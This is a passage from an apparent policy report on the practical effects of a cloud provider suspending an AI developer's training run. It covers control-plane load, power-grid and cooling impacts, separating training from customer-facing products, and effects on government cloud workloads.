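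The developer's own programs could add to the load. A program whose key has stopped working often retries automatically. If each of 50,000 servers tried once a second, the control plane would have to refuse three million requests a minute. Retries were part of the problem on 29 September 2026, when a Microsoft update in Sweden cleared stored copies of account information. Requests to the service that supplies this information rose to about 20 times their normal level, and customers of Azure's OpenAI service had intermittent failures for nearly six hours. Microsoft responded by adding limits on requests to that service. Limits for each customer would help contain a suspended developer's retries.

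Suspending a very large customer may also involve custom quotas or a suspension feature that nobody has ever used. Google's faulty quota check was in place for two weeks before it first ran and failed. Blank values are a particular danger, since they led to that outage, Cloudflare's route withdrawals and the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud. Setting the developer's quota to zero is therefore probably safer than leaving it blank.

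The provider can reduce the surge by stopping servers more slowly. At 1,000 servers a minute, stopping 50,000 would take 50 minutes, which is well within the deadline if the order allows a few hours. Google's test of preemption on simulated workloads suggests that a faster shutdown may be possible.

If the provider runs the scheduler, it can stop the training while adding very little load to the rest of the control plane. It ends the job, puts a hold on it, and leaves the idle machines assigned to the developer. It can then withdraw the machines over the following days.

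## What happens to power and cooling when a large training job stops at once?

A large grid can probably absorb the sudden end of one training job. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia abruptly stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid, far more than the published figure for any training job, and the grid operator reported no significant effect on reliability. The danger is greater on a small grid, at a site that generates its own electricity, or when a provider disconnects the power supply instead of stopping the computation.

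### Why a sudden loss of demand matters

A grid can store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. The generators on a grid turn in step, and in the United States their alternating current completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a large customer stops using power, steam or gas keeps driving the generators as hard as before but against less resistance, so the generators speed up slightly and the frequency rises across the whole grid.

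*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper on smoothing the power use of AI training, gives the normal range of grid frequency as 59.9 to 60.1 Hz and warns that frequencies outside it can damage equipment. Power stations can lower the frequency by reducing their output, but even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only about 10 to 20 MW a minute.

Voltage rises too, mostly near where the demand disappeared. Voltage drops along a power line, and it drops more when the line is heavily loaded. Utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise the local voltage. If the demand suddenly disappears, the capacitors keep raising the voltage even though the line is losing less of it, so the voltage can be too high until the utility disconnects them.

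Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, explain that grids have relied for a century on millions of customers switching things on and off at different times, so that their small changes in demand mostly cancel out. A training job doesn't fit this pattern because tens of thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power use together.

### Power swings in ordinary training

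GPUs use far less power while exchanging results than while calculating. Jensen and colleagues report that the power use of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, falls by 80% within milliseconds. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, demand might drop from 35 MW to 7 MW and then jump back, and this can happen every few seconds. Demand also drops when the job saves a checkpoint, restarts or has a fault.

At first, a suspension therefore looks much like an ordinary pause in training, but power demand stays low instead of returning within seconds.

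A suspension also ends the training job's repeated swings in power demand. Zhang and Rose (2026) of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, warn in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* that unrestricted swings in a large customer's demand could cause catastrophic damage to generators.

Operators can fill pauses in training with useless calculations that keep the GPUs busy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this at a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 GPUs. The filler calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slow training by less than 3%. In Meta's test, they eliminated the power swings but used extra electricity.

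Capping each GPU's power also helps, because demand then falls from a lower peak. Meta caps its GPUs at 1,020 of a possible 1,200 watts, mainly so that a fixed power supply can run more of them. NVIDIA's GB300 racks can cap power during startup and lower it gradually at the end of a job.

Batteries can absorb the swings without wasting the energy. EasyRider is a battery device that sits between a rack and its power supply. It charges when the rack's power use falls and discharges when power use rises, so grid demand changes over tens of seconds instead of milliseconds. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts for a similar device at $3,500. At that price, the parts for a 1,000 MW site would cost $350 million.

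### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, part of a 230-kilovolt power line came loose in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment isolated the line correctly, but many nearby data centres still switched to backup power. These are preliminary findings from the regional grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion Energy, presented in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

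The first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage led more data centres to switch away from grid power, removing another 1,099 MW. The total of 4,069 MW is slightly more than PJM's overall estimate of about 3,800 MW.

The grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz, just inside the normal range. Much of the surplus power flowed into neighbouring grids, and PJM's exports rose from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in half a minute. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in about nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by the industry standard. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, which reduced the high voltage, and operators corrected the rest. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

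PJM said in August that the event had not significantly affected the grid's reliability. In November, while proposing new rules, PJM (2026) called the scale and speed of such transfers a serious threat to the grid. Both statements can be true, because operators coped with this event but might not cope with a larger one.

Earlier events were smaller. In July 2024, a failed component on another line in northern Virginia led data centres to remove about 1,500 MW of demand. Dominion reported in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) that the voltage rose by 10 kilovolts and operators had to disconnect nine capacitor banks within seven minutes. The data centres took more than three hours to return. PJM had another event of about the same size in February 2025.

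In each case a fault on the grid came first, and the data centres' servers kept running on backup power. A suspension stops the servers themselves without a grid fault, but it causes the same sudden loss of demand for everyone else on the grid. Because the provider knows when a suspension will happen, it can warn the grid operator beforehand.

### What the new rules cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about data centres on 4 May 2026. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid planners to find out how fast each large data centre could reduce or increase its demand, in megawatts per minute. It also asks grid operators to set up direct communication with data centres so they can give instructions in an emergency.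 A provider could use the same channel to give grid operators notice of a suspension. There is no penalty for ignoring the alert, so the channel may not exist everywhere.

Most of the newer rules cover ride-through, the ability of a large electricity user to stay connected during a brief grid disturbance. Texas has had such rules since 1 August 2026, although many existing data centres are exempt. PJM filed a proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on 16 November. It would apply to data centres of 50 MW or more from January 2027 and give existing ones a year to comply. NERC also submitted a proposal that month, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), but its first standards won't set minimum ride-through requirements. NERC expects to add those in 2027.

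A ride-through rule only forbids a data centre from disconnecting from the grid in response to a disturbance, so it wouldn't stop a provider from shutting down a training job. A limit on how fast demand may change would be more relevant. PJM says it still has to develop one, and Dominion plans to include one in its own connection requirements. For now, a provider in PJM's area would have to ask how fast its demand may change.

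### Stopping a 1,000 MW job

Suppose a training job uses 1,000 MW, and its demand falls by 80% when it stops. The grid loses 800 MW, while the idle servers go on using the other 200 MW. PJM's event gives a rough idea of the effect on frequency:

0.092 Hz × (800 ÷ 3,800) = about 0.02 Hz.

The grid frequency would rise from 60 Hz to about 60.02 Hz, well within the normal range. This estimate assumes that the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before PJM's event, that it rises in proportion to the lost demand, and that generators respond as they did that morning. At night, when fewer generators are running, the same stop could have a larger effect.

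A 1,000 MW job would also be far larger than any in the published accounts. It would need about 514,000 GPUs at Fairwater's density of 72 GPUs per 140-kilowatt rack. The 75,000-GPU job that OpenAI and Microsoft's engineers described would use about 146 MW at the same density, and stopping it would remove about 117 MW.

The provider could also reduce the demand gradually. At 50 MW a minute, the 1,000 MW job would take

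800 MW ÷ 50 MW per minute = 16 minutes.

Three to five fast gas turbines could lower their output in step with that reduction. After an instant stop, power stations would be producing 800 MW too much before they could begin to respond. PJM recovered from a surplus nearly five times as large in nine minutes, so a gradual reduction there would be a precaution, though it would cause little difficulty if an order allowed a few hours.

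### Does the equipment for training swings cover a full stop?

Most of this equipment can smooth the power change in the first moments of a stop, but not over the next quarter of an hour. The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks smooth changes that last up to about 60 milliseconds. EasyRider's batteries can spread a drop over about 40 seconds, but an 800 MW drop would still average 1,200 MW a minute, 24 times as fast as the ramp in the example.

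A longer ramp needs much more storage. If demand falls steadily by 800 MW over 16 minutes, the batteries have to absorb an average of 400 MW during that time, or about 107 MWh. If it falls over 40 seconds, they have to absorb only 4.4 MWh.

The backup batteries that many data centres already have wouldn't help much. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains that they hold only a few minutes' supply and aren't meant to smooth repeated swings in demand. Operators also keep them nearly full in case of a power cut, which leaves little room to absorb a surplus.

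Filler computation could produce a long ramp, but only if it continued after the training stopped. Meta's filler is a setting that engineers turn on for a job, so it would presumably end with the job, and a provider would need its own version. The provider could then stop the training immediately, start filler on the idle GPUs, and turn it off for a small group of GPUs at a time over 16 minutes. Meta's filler draws about a fifth less than the GPUs' power limit, so power could still drop noticeably at the start. The filler's electricity would cost only a few thousand dollars at typical wholesale prices.

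Shutting down the training job itself in small groups of GPUs wouldn't work as well, because in an ordinary job the other GPUs would fall idle soon after the first group stopped. Lowering the power limit on every GPU together would avoid this. Meta has software that does this when a switchboard nears its limit, which slows the jobs without stopping them. But the model would continue to train while the power came down, which an authority might not accept.

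### Smaller grids and private power plants

The Texas grid is more exposed than PJM's because it is largely separate from the rest of the country. PJM belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, so generators far beyond its area helped to absorb the surplus in July, while Texas has to rely mainly on its own generators. 800 MW is about 1.5% of average demand in Texas, based on Bashir and colleagues' figures.

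According to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), its grid can lose at most 3,200 MW of demand at once after a disturbance and keep its frequency stable. The loss that PJM handled in July would have exceeded this limit. Stopping the 1,000 MW job would use up nearly a third of it.

The limit also depends on which power stations are running. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that an earlier study used the worst conditions in ERCOT's records, at 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, when generators had unusually little room to reduce their output. As recently as October 2025, ERCOT was using a threshold of 2,600 MW.

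OpenAI's campus at Abilene is on the Texas grid. If all 824 MW of its computers were training and cut their demand by 80%, the grid would lose about 660 MW of demand, or a fifth of the limit. That seems safe by itself, but other data centres might disconnect at the same time. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, simulated short circuits on the Texas grid and found four groups of large users, two of them in West Texas, that could each drop between 5,400 and 6,000 MW. In May, none of these groups was yet using more than 3,200 MW. The simulations also began with a fall in voltage, whereas stopping a job raises it, so they don't show that a suspension would make these users disconnect.

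A site that runs entirely on its own power plant has the least protection. Suppose ten 100 MW gas turbines supply the 1,000 MW job. If each can reduce its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, together they need four to eight minutes to match an 800 MW drop. With no grid to absorb the surplus in the meantime, the turbines would speed up, and safety equipment would probably shut down some or all of them within seconds. Any other customer at the site could then lose power, even though the provider had stopped only the developer's job.

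A private plant is also more exposed to the ordinary swings in power demand during training. ERCOT's FAQ notes that power lines weaken such swings over distance, so a generator beside the data centre takes their full force. Such a site would therefore need large batteries or other equipment to absorb swings even if no one ever suspended a customer. That equipment might also handle a full stop, depending on how much energy it could absorb.

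### Neighbours on the same substation

A substation lowers the voltage from high-voltage lines for nearby customers. In the Virginia events, the lost demand was spread over many substations, between 18 and 40 in the events that Dominion described in February 2026. A large training job may draw power through only one or two. If it stopped suddenly, it would hardly affect the frequency of a large grid but could raise the voltage more sharply for nearby customers.

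Many data centres have backup supplies that switch to battery when the voltage is too high. Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, told NERC's conference that most of its older models in one product family switch at 115% of normal voltage. With newer software they stay connected for at least five seconds at up to 120%. If Dominion measured the 10-kilovolt rise in July 2024 on its 230-kilovolt network, the voltage rose by only about 4%, well below those levels. But the second wave in July 2026 is evidence that a voltage rise can still make more data centres disconnect from the grid.

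If a neighbouring data centre switches to battery, its servers should keep running, but the grid loses more demand and the voltage may rise further. Ride-through rules are meant to interrupt this sequence. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) describes ERCOT's draft of February 2026, which would require data centres to stay connected indefinitely at up to 110% of normal voltage and for two seconds at up to 120%.

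The settings at nearby data centres may matter more than their distance from a disturbance. Dominion found that some data centres stayed connected to the grid throughout a disturbance, regardless of how near they were to the fault. Others responded differently from one another even when they had the same owner and experienced similar voltages. A provider could therefore check how nearby data centres responded to past disturbances before deciding how quickly to stop a job.

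Power lines near the site could also become overloaded, because when a large customer stops using power from a nearby power station, the station's output has to travel elsewhere. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*, from an association of grid engineers, explains that this can immediately push the flow on a group of lines above its safe limit. ERCOT has lowered some limits in advance to leave room for such a loss, so nearby power stations can't sell as much electricity.

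Stopping a large job can free power for other jobs in the same data centre. When a switchboard at Meta's site reaches 97% of its limit, Meta's software slows GPUs in the racks the switchboard supplies. If one large job on that switchboard ended, the other jobs could run at full power again.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so stopping the 1,000 MW job would remove about 800 MW of heat from the cooling system. Neither the Virginia events nor ordinary training swings show what would happen next. The servers in Virginia kept running, and ordinary swings last only seconds, so the coolant in the pipes can even them out.

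The effect depends on how many customers share the cooling. In Meta's data centre, each rack of 36 GPUs has its own pair of cooling units instead of a central supply of cooling liquid, so stopping one rack should make little difference to the liquid in the next. But at Microsoft's Atlanta site, one chiller plant removes the heat from all the AI servers.

In a shared system, the pumps, fans and chillers have to slow down as the heat disappears. If they respond too slowly, everyone on the loop gets coolant that is colder than it should be. Slightly cold coolant doesn't harm servers, but moisture can form on very cold pipes. A chiller with too little heat to remove may also switch off, and the remaining customers could run short of cooling if it is slow to restart. Cooling plants already adjust to changes in weather and computing load, so none of this is likely to be serious if the controls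 work properly. Ramping the job down over 16 minutes would give the controls more time to respond.

The voltage could also cause cooling equipment to fail. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) reports that data centre companies said cooling machinery might not be able to stay connected through the same disturbances as the computers. ERCOT refused a full exemption for this machinery because losing the cooling load would add to the overall loss of demand. If a neighbour's chillers stopped while its servers kept running on batteries, the servers would begin to heat up.

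Liquid-cooled servers can heat up very quickly if the pumps stop. In a 140-kilowatt rack holding 100 litres of water, for example, the water would warm by about 20°C in a minute, and the servers would have to slow down or switch off to avoid damage. A pump failure is therefore much more dangerous for other customers than the sudden drop in heat when the developer's cluster stops.

### Disconnecting a feeder

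Everything so far assumes that the provider stops the computation but leaves the electricity on. The provider could instead disconnect a feeder, the cable or circuit that carries power to part of a site. This cuts power to the network switches, storage, pumps and fans on that circuit as well as the servers.

At Meta's site, each main switchboard supplies about 2.7 MW of computing equipment and 300 kW of cooling. The site has five buildings, each with four halls, and each hall has three of these switchboards. The racks on a switchboard include network and supporting equipment as well as GPUs, and Meta distributes the racks unevenly. Cutting power to one switchboard could stop machines that a job elsewhere in the building relies on.

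Disconnecting the whole site also removes more demand from the grid than stopping the job does. Stopping the 1,000 MW job leaves 200 MW of idle servers connected, but disconnecting the site removes those servers, the cooling and other customers' computers. According to Huang (2026), *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, ERCOT limits how much demand can depend on one connection so that no single fault cuts off more than 1,000 MW at newer projects. The rule applies to faults, and older sites are exempt, but it suggests that disconnecting a gigawatt campus all at once would be about the largest such loss ERCOT is willing to plan for.

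Cutting a site's grid supply may not stop the training. If the GPUs have backup power, the grid would lose all of the site's demand while the model continued to train. Training would stop at a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup power.

A provider that has to cut the power can avoid most of these problems by stopping the computation first. Once the servers are idle, opening the feeders removes only the remaining fifth of the job's demand, and staff have had time to check what else is on each circuit.

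## Can training be stopped while the developer's own products keep running?

A developer can stop training while keeping its products running. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some frontier training by August 2026, and in September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. But OpenAI chose to pause and knew which jobs to stop. A provider acting without the developer's help would have to distinguish training from other work that may use the same machines, accounts and files.

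### What training and products share

Many AI chips can both train models and run products, and developers move them between the two. Anthropic has built software for this, which it calls an orchestration layer. The software assigns work to chips across several cloud providers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Amazon knows which of its chips Anthropic rents, but probably only Anthropic's software reliably records which ones are serving customers at a given moment.

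Some hardware is becoming more specialised. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes a chip the company designed for running finished models. If a provider had to stop training quickly, it could shut down chips like these last.

Inference chips can also be used for training, though, because reinforcement learning needs some machines to answer practice problems and others to adjust the model. Answering practice problems can look much like serving customers. The best clue may be where the requests come from, since customers' requests arrive from the internet and practice problems come from inside the cluster. This clue isn't conclusive, because some practice tasks involve browsing the web and the developer's own staff use its models for ordinary work.

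If the provider stopped only the machines that adjust the model, customers would notice nothing, but some GPUs would needlessly keep answering practice problems until someone shut them down.

If the developer keeps research and products in separate accounts, the provider can suspend only the research account, provided the products don't rely on anything stored there.

The developer's products may well rely on model files in the storage account that the provider closes. A running copy of the model can keep answering because it is already in the GPUs' memory. But servers fail and restart, and a restarted copy would have no files to load. The product would lose capacity over hours or days, and its users might not connect the trouble with the suspension.

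The provider could instead make the storage read-only, so that products could still load their models but the training job could not save checkpoints. This might not stop the training, because some software would keep running after a failed save. It could also break the products, which have to store customers' conversations and uploaded files. The provider would need to know which folders belong to which activity, and the developer is the obvious source.

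### How much of the computing serves customers

Leading developers seem to spend more on computing for research than for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

Training and inference spending were closer in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, which made inference 40% of the combined total. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a press report of the company's profit margin, so the difference between the two years may come partly from the method.

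OpenAI's accounts are harder to divide. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, while its cost of revenue, which is probably largely inference, was $7.5 billion. Because research spending also includes salaries, a fairer comparison might use only the $10.59 billion of it that went to Microsoft. Serving customers would then account for roughly 40% of the combined total, though this is still a guess because neither figure is purely computing.

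A single training run uses a much smaller share of a developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both used most of their research computing for other work, such as experiments. If the same is true of the largest American developers, stopping one frontier run would leave most of the developer's research running, along with its products.

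All these figures describe spending over months, so a provider can't use them to work out how many GPUs are serving customers on the day an order arrives. That number could be quite different from what the figures suggest if a large training run has just started.

### Models sold by the cloud provider

Customers can often get the same model from either its developer or a cloud provider. The developer offers it through its own service, such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Cloud providers sell access through Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The two versions may give nearly identical answers, but a suspension could stop one and leave the other running.

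Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says the cloud provider hosts the second kind, and the developer may have no operational control over the machines. It might be unable to switch them to research, for instance. Amazon says it runs Bedrock's models in accounts that its own staff operate and that model developers can't enter. Microsoft says the OpenAI models it sells don't interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API. Suspending the developer's account should therefore leave these services running, though they would get no new versions from the developer during the suspension.

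If a cloud provider chose which machines to suspend by looking at what it bills to Anthropic, it could mistakenly include machines that serve its own Bedrock or Vertex AI customers. This is because Anthropic pays for the computing behind the Claude models that cloud providers sell, records all the revenue, and gives the providers a share. By contrast, OpenAI did not pay for the computing that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, and since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue.

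The company that sells access to a model doesn't always run it. When Claude reached Microsoft Foundry in late 2025, Anthropic said that it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and that Microsoft handled access and billing. Under that arrangement, a company that dealt only with Microsoft could lose Claude if a different provider suspended Anthropic. Epoch AI listed Microsoft among Claude's hosts in September 2026, so the arrangement may have changed.

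| Service | Who runs the model | Who pays for the computing | Effect of suspending the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, the Claude apps, and the developers' own APIs | The developer, mostly on rented machines | The developer | Stops on that provider's machines |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Should keep running |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI | Amazon or Google | Anthropic | Should keep running, unless the provider selects machines by who pays for them |
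| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic at launch; possibly Microsoft since | Anthropic | Depends on who runs it now |

Provider-run services are a large part of Anthropic's business. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic earns over 40% of its revenue from sales through the marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. Many of those customers might keep access to Claude even if a provider suspended everything Anthropic ran itself.

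OpenAI's customers would have less backup capacity. By Epoch AI's high estimate, Microsoft's machines for running OpenAI models amount to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and they already serve customers, so they could not take over ChatGPT's work.

This protection does not apply if the authority wants to take the model itself out of use. The order would then also have to cover the copies the provider runs, because suspending the developer's account would leave them available.

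### Who depends on the products

Losing ChatGPT for a day would be an inconvenience for many of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, but businesses may find it harder to wait. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users in February, and CTV News later quoted the company as saying its models reached more than two million businesses.

Automated calls from software are a better sign of dependence on the models than the number of people using them. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The people whose requests produce this traffic may never have heard of the model behind the software they use.

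These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much people use the models, not how much harm an interruption would do. A program that summarises old documents overnight may send more tokens than a customer-service line, but it can wait until the next day.

### OpenAI's outage of 10 June 2025

OpenAI has published an account of losing part of its inference capacity without warning. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on its GPU servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. The restart caused a conflict with another networking program that OpenAI ran on the same servers, which deleted the servers' routes. The GPUs still had power but could not communicate.

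OpenAI reports that about 5% of requests were still failing two hours later, while it was rebalancing the remaining capacity. The failure rate then rose, peaking between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. The peak may reflect rising demand, since those hours cover most of the working day in western Europe.

Engineers had to reinstall the software on the affected servers because OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring their connections. They began at 2 a.m. and had an automated process for the remaining servers almost five hours later. The API recovered fully at 12:30 p.m. and everything else by 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the trouble began.

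The effects also reached other companies' customers. Prepr, a software company, posted a notice that its AI features were disrupted, and Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) records that the notice stayed open for 19 hours and 51 minutes. The features were probably not down for that same period, because Prepr posted it about six hours after OpenAI's trouble started and closed it the next morning in Europe, nearly 13 hours after OpenAI says the API had recovered.

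A provider that blocked a developer's network would cut off its servers much as happened in OpenAI's June outage, though probably at the switches, where the change is easier to reverse. In other ways, a suspension would be worse for users. A full suspension could stop all requests, whereas about two-thirds of ChatGPT requests succeeded even at the peak of the outage. OpenAI's engineers could also start repairs at once. After a suspension, a developer's engineers would have to wait for permission and then might need many hours to restore service.

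### Where the demand goes

When a popular service stops, some of its users try a competitor. If enough of them move at once, the competitor may slow down or fail for its existing customers.

On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had trouble. ChatGPT failed first, and press reports suggested that its users might have switched to the other two and overloaded them. The sequence fits that explanation, but nobody publicly showed that one failure caused the others. All three services are much larger now, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen today.

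Simultaneous failures can also have a shared cause. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic both used it to deliver their websites. There is little evidence of displaced demand from the past two years. OpenAI's account of its June 2025 outage describes its errors and repairs but not where users went.

A simple example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose three services handle 50, 30 and 20 units of demand, and the largest one stops. If a fifth of its users move, they bring 10 units to the other two, which together had 50. Those two now have 60 units, or 20% more. In general,

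extra load on the others = share of users who move × demand at the stopped service ÷ demand at the others.

If half the users moved, the extra load would be 50%. The effect on each service also depends on how those users divide among them. If all 10 units went to the smallest service, its demand would rise by 50%, from 20 to 30, while demand on the middle service would not change.

Whether the extra 20% causes failures depends on how much spare capacity competitors have. If they normally use 80% of their capacity, their limit is 62.5 units and they can handle all 60. If they normally use 90%, their limit is about 55.6 units, so they would be 4.4 units short and about 7% of requests would fail or have to wait. Competitors could reduce the shortfall by limiting free users or giving shorter answers, but this too would be a loss for their existing users.

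The competitors would struggle to add capacity quickly. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent more at short notice, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it spent $5 billion doing so in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That was about half its computing bill for the quarter, judging from the second-quarter bill of $5.6 billion and the 77% increase that Strauss and O'Reilly report.

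Many AI chips are outside any one developer's control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But most of the other chips are already in use, so a competitor could get them only by paying enough to displace another user.

A suspended developer that rents from several providers could try to move its products to the ones that hadn't suspended it, and software like Anthropic's orchestration layer would make this easier. Its customers would get service back sooner, but the developer might bid for the same chips as smaller tenants at those providers, which could make short-term machines scarce or more expensive. The developer could also move the training job, unless the order covered every provider.

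Providers may also gain when a suspension displaces a developer's users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, and Forlini notes that they are also its investors, customers and competitors. If Google suspended Anthropic's products along with a training run, some of the displaced users would presumably switch to Google's own Gemini. Anthropic could suspect Google of intending this even if it didn't, and such suspicion could make a developer less willing to help the provider find the right machines to suspend.

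### Stopping only the training

Suspending only training avoids this displacement, because the developer's users have no reason to leave. It may also improve the developer's products by freeing GPUs for inference.

Suppose the largest service in the example uses 30% of its developer's GPUs to handle its 50 units of demand, close to the proportion in Anthropic's accounts. The other 70% do research, and the suspended run uses a fifth of those, or 14% of all the GPUs. If the developer moves them to inference, it has 44% of its GPUs serving customers, where it had 30%. It could then handle about

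50 × 44 ÷ 30 = 73 units.

The service could handle nearly 50% more requests. If the developer had been renting expensive short-term machines to meet demand, it could give up some of them, which would help other tenants.

The gain from reassigning the GPUs depends on whether they suit inference and whether the developer has enough demand to use them. Reassignment also takes time, as it does in a shared pool, because each group of GPUs has to load the finished model before it can answer requests. The authority may not allow reassignment, because GPUs moved to inference are still linked by a fast network and could go back to training. If it doubted the developer's good faith, it might insist that the GPUs stay idle, and the products would carry on as before.

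The provider could allow the move and watch for signs of training. Synchronised traffic among thousands of GPUs would suggest that a large training job had restarted. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect, because a fairly small group of machines can update the model while a much larger group does what looks like ordinary inference.

A ban on all training could still harm the products over time. Developers use small training jobs to correct faults in released models, such as a tendency to give dangerous medical advice. Users would lose nothing on the first day, but a fault discovered in the second week might remain until the ban ended, unless the developer could block the bad answers another way.

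## What would happen to government workloads?

Suspending a cluster could affect government agencies that share infrastructure with it or use the developer's models. The risk from shared infrastructure is small for work in clouds built for governments and larger for public services that run in ordinary commercial regions. Losing a model could be harder to recover from. In 2026 the US Defense Department took about seven months to replace Anthropic's Claude, which kept working in the meantime.

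### Separate clouds for government

Amazon and Microsoft offer US agencies three levels of separation. Agencies can run public websites and other less sensitive work in the same commercial regions that companies use. For sensitive but unclassified work, they can use a government region, such as AWS GovCloud or Azure Government. Classified work goes to regions with no connection to the public internet.

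AWS opened GovCloud in 2011 and added a second region in 2018 to make it more resilient. GovCloud has its own data centres, network and identity system, so keys from an ordinary AWS account don't work there. Amazon employs US citizens on US soil to operate it. Azure Government has its own sites and its own copy of Microsoft's identity service, and Microsoft screens the staff who run it.

These barriers should protect agencies from mistakes made in the commercial cloud. If an employee picked the wrong customer while suspending an AI developer's commercial account, the command would go to a control plane that doesn't manage GovCloud's machines.

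Official approvals set a minimum separation between customers. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and the Defense Department also grades them by "impact level". GovCloud has FedRAMP Class D approval and Defense Department authorisation at levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified data. Level 5 requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, but level 4 allows separation by software. GovCloud also accepts companies that work with the government, so an agency's level 4 work may share equipment with a contractor's.

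An AI developer could be one of those companies. If a provider suspended every account in the developer's name, it might interrupt government work that the authority never meant to stop.

Google relies more on software, using its Assured Workloads service to apply government security rules to customers in ordinary regions instead of moving them to a separate cloud. A fault like the one in June 2025, which crashed Google's quota-checking software in every region, could therefore affect those customers too.

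Outsiders can check much less about classified regions. Amazon and Microsoft say publicly that these regions have no link to the internet and that the staff hold security clearances. They don't publish power feeds, cooling layouts or lists of tenants. Their statements are good evidence that a command in a commercial control plane can't reach a classified region, but not evidence of whether the region has its own substation.

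### What government regions may still share

Separate regions can run the same software and so share its flaws. After its October 2025 outage, AWS turned off the faulty address-updating program worldwide, although the program had failed only in Virginia. A government region could contain a similar hidden flaw. A suspension elsewhere wouldn't normally trigger it, but might if the provider wrote new software to carry out the order and installed it in every region.

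Billing also links government accounts to commercial ones. Amazon charges each GovCloud account through an ordinary AWS account, so staff closing a developer's commercial accounts would need to check for government accounts attached to them.

Electricity is harder to assess. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says that the Pentagon's main cloud programme uses the same commercial power and "server backbones" as industry. It cites no documents for this, and its claim about servers is hard to reconcile with the separation required at level 5. Shared power is more plausible, because even a separate data centre usually draws on the public grid. But when Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2026, their servers kept running on backup power, so a government site with working backup should survive a similar disturbance.

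Government regions may also host large AI clusters in the future. AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US agencies and their "technology partners". If an AI developer trained models there as a partner, agencies' workloads could run much closer to a suspended cluster than they would today.

### Commercial outages that reached governments

The October 2025 outage only partly tests GovCloud's separation from AWS's commercial regions. AWS reported that the outage stopped some database queries in "all regions" for about an hour and a half, because they relied on the identity system in Virginia. AWS probably meant all commercial regions, since GovCloud has its own identity system, but its account doesn't mention GovCloud.

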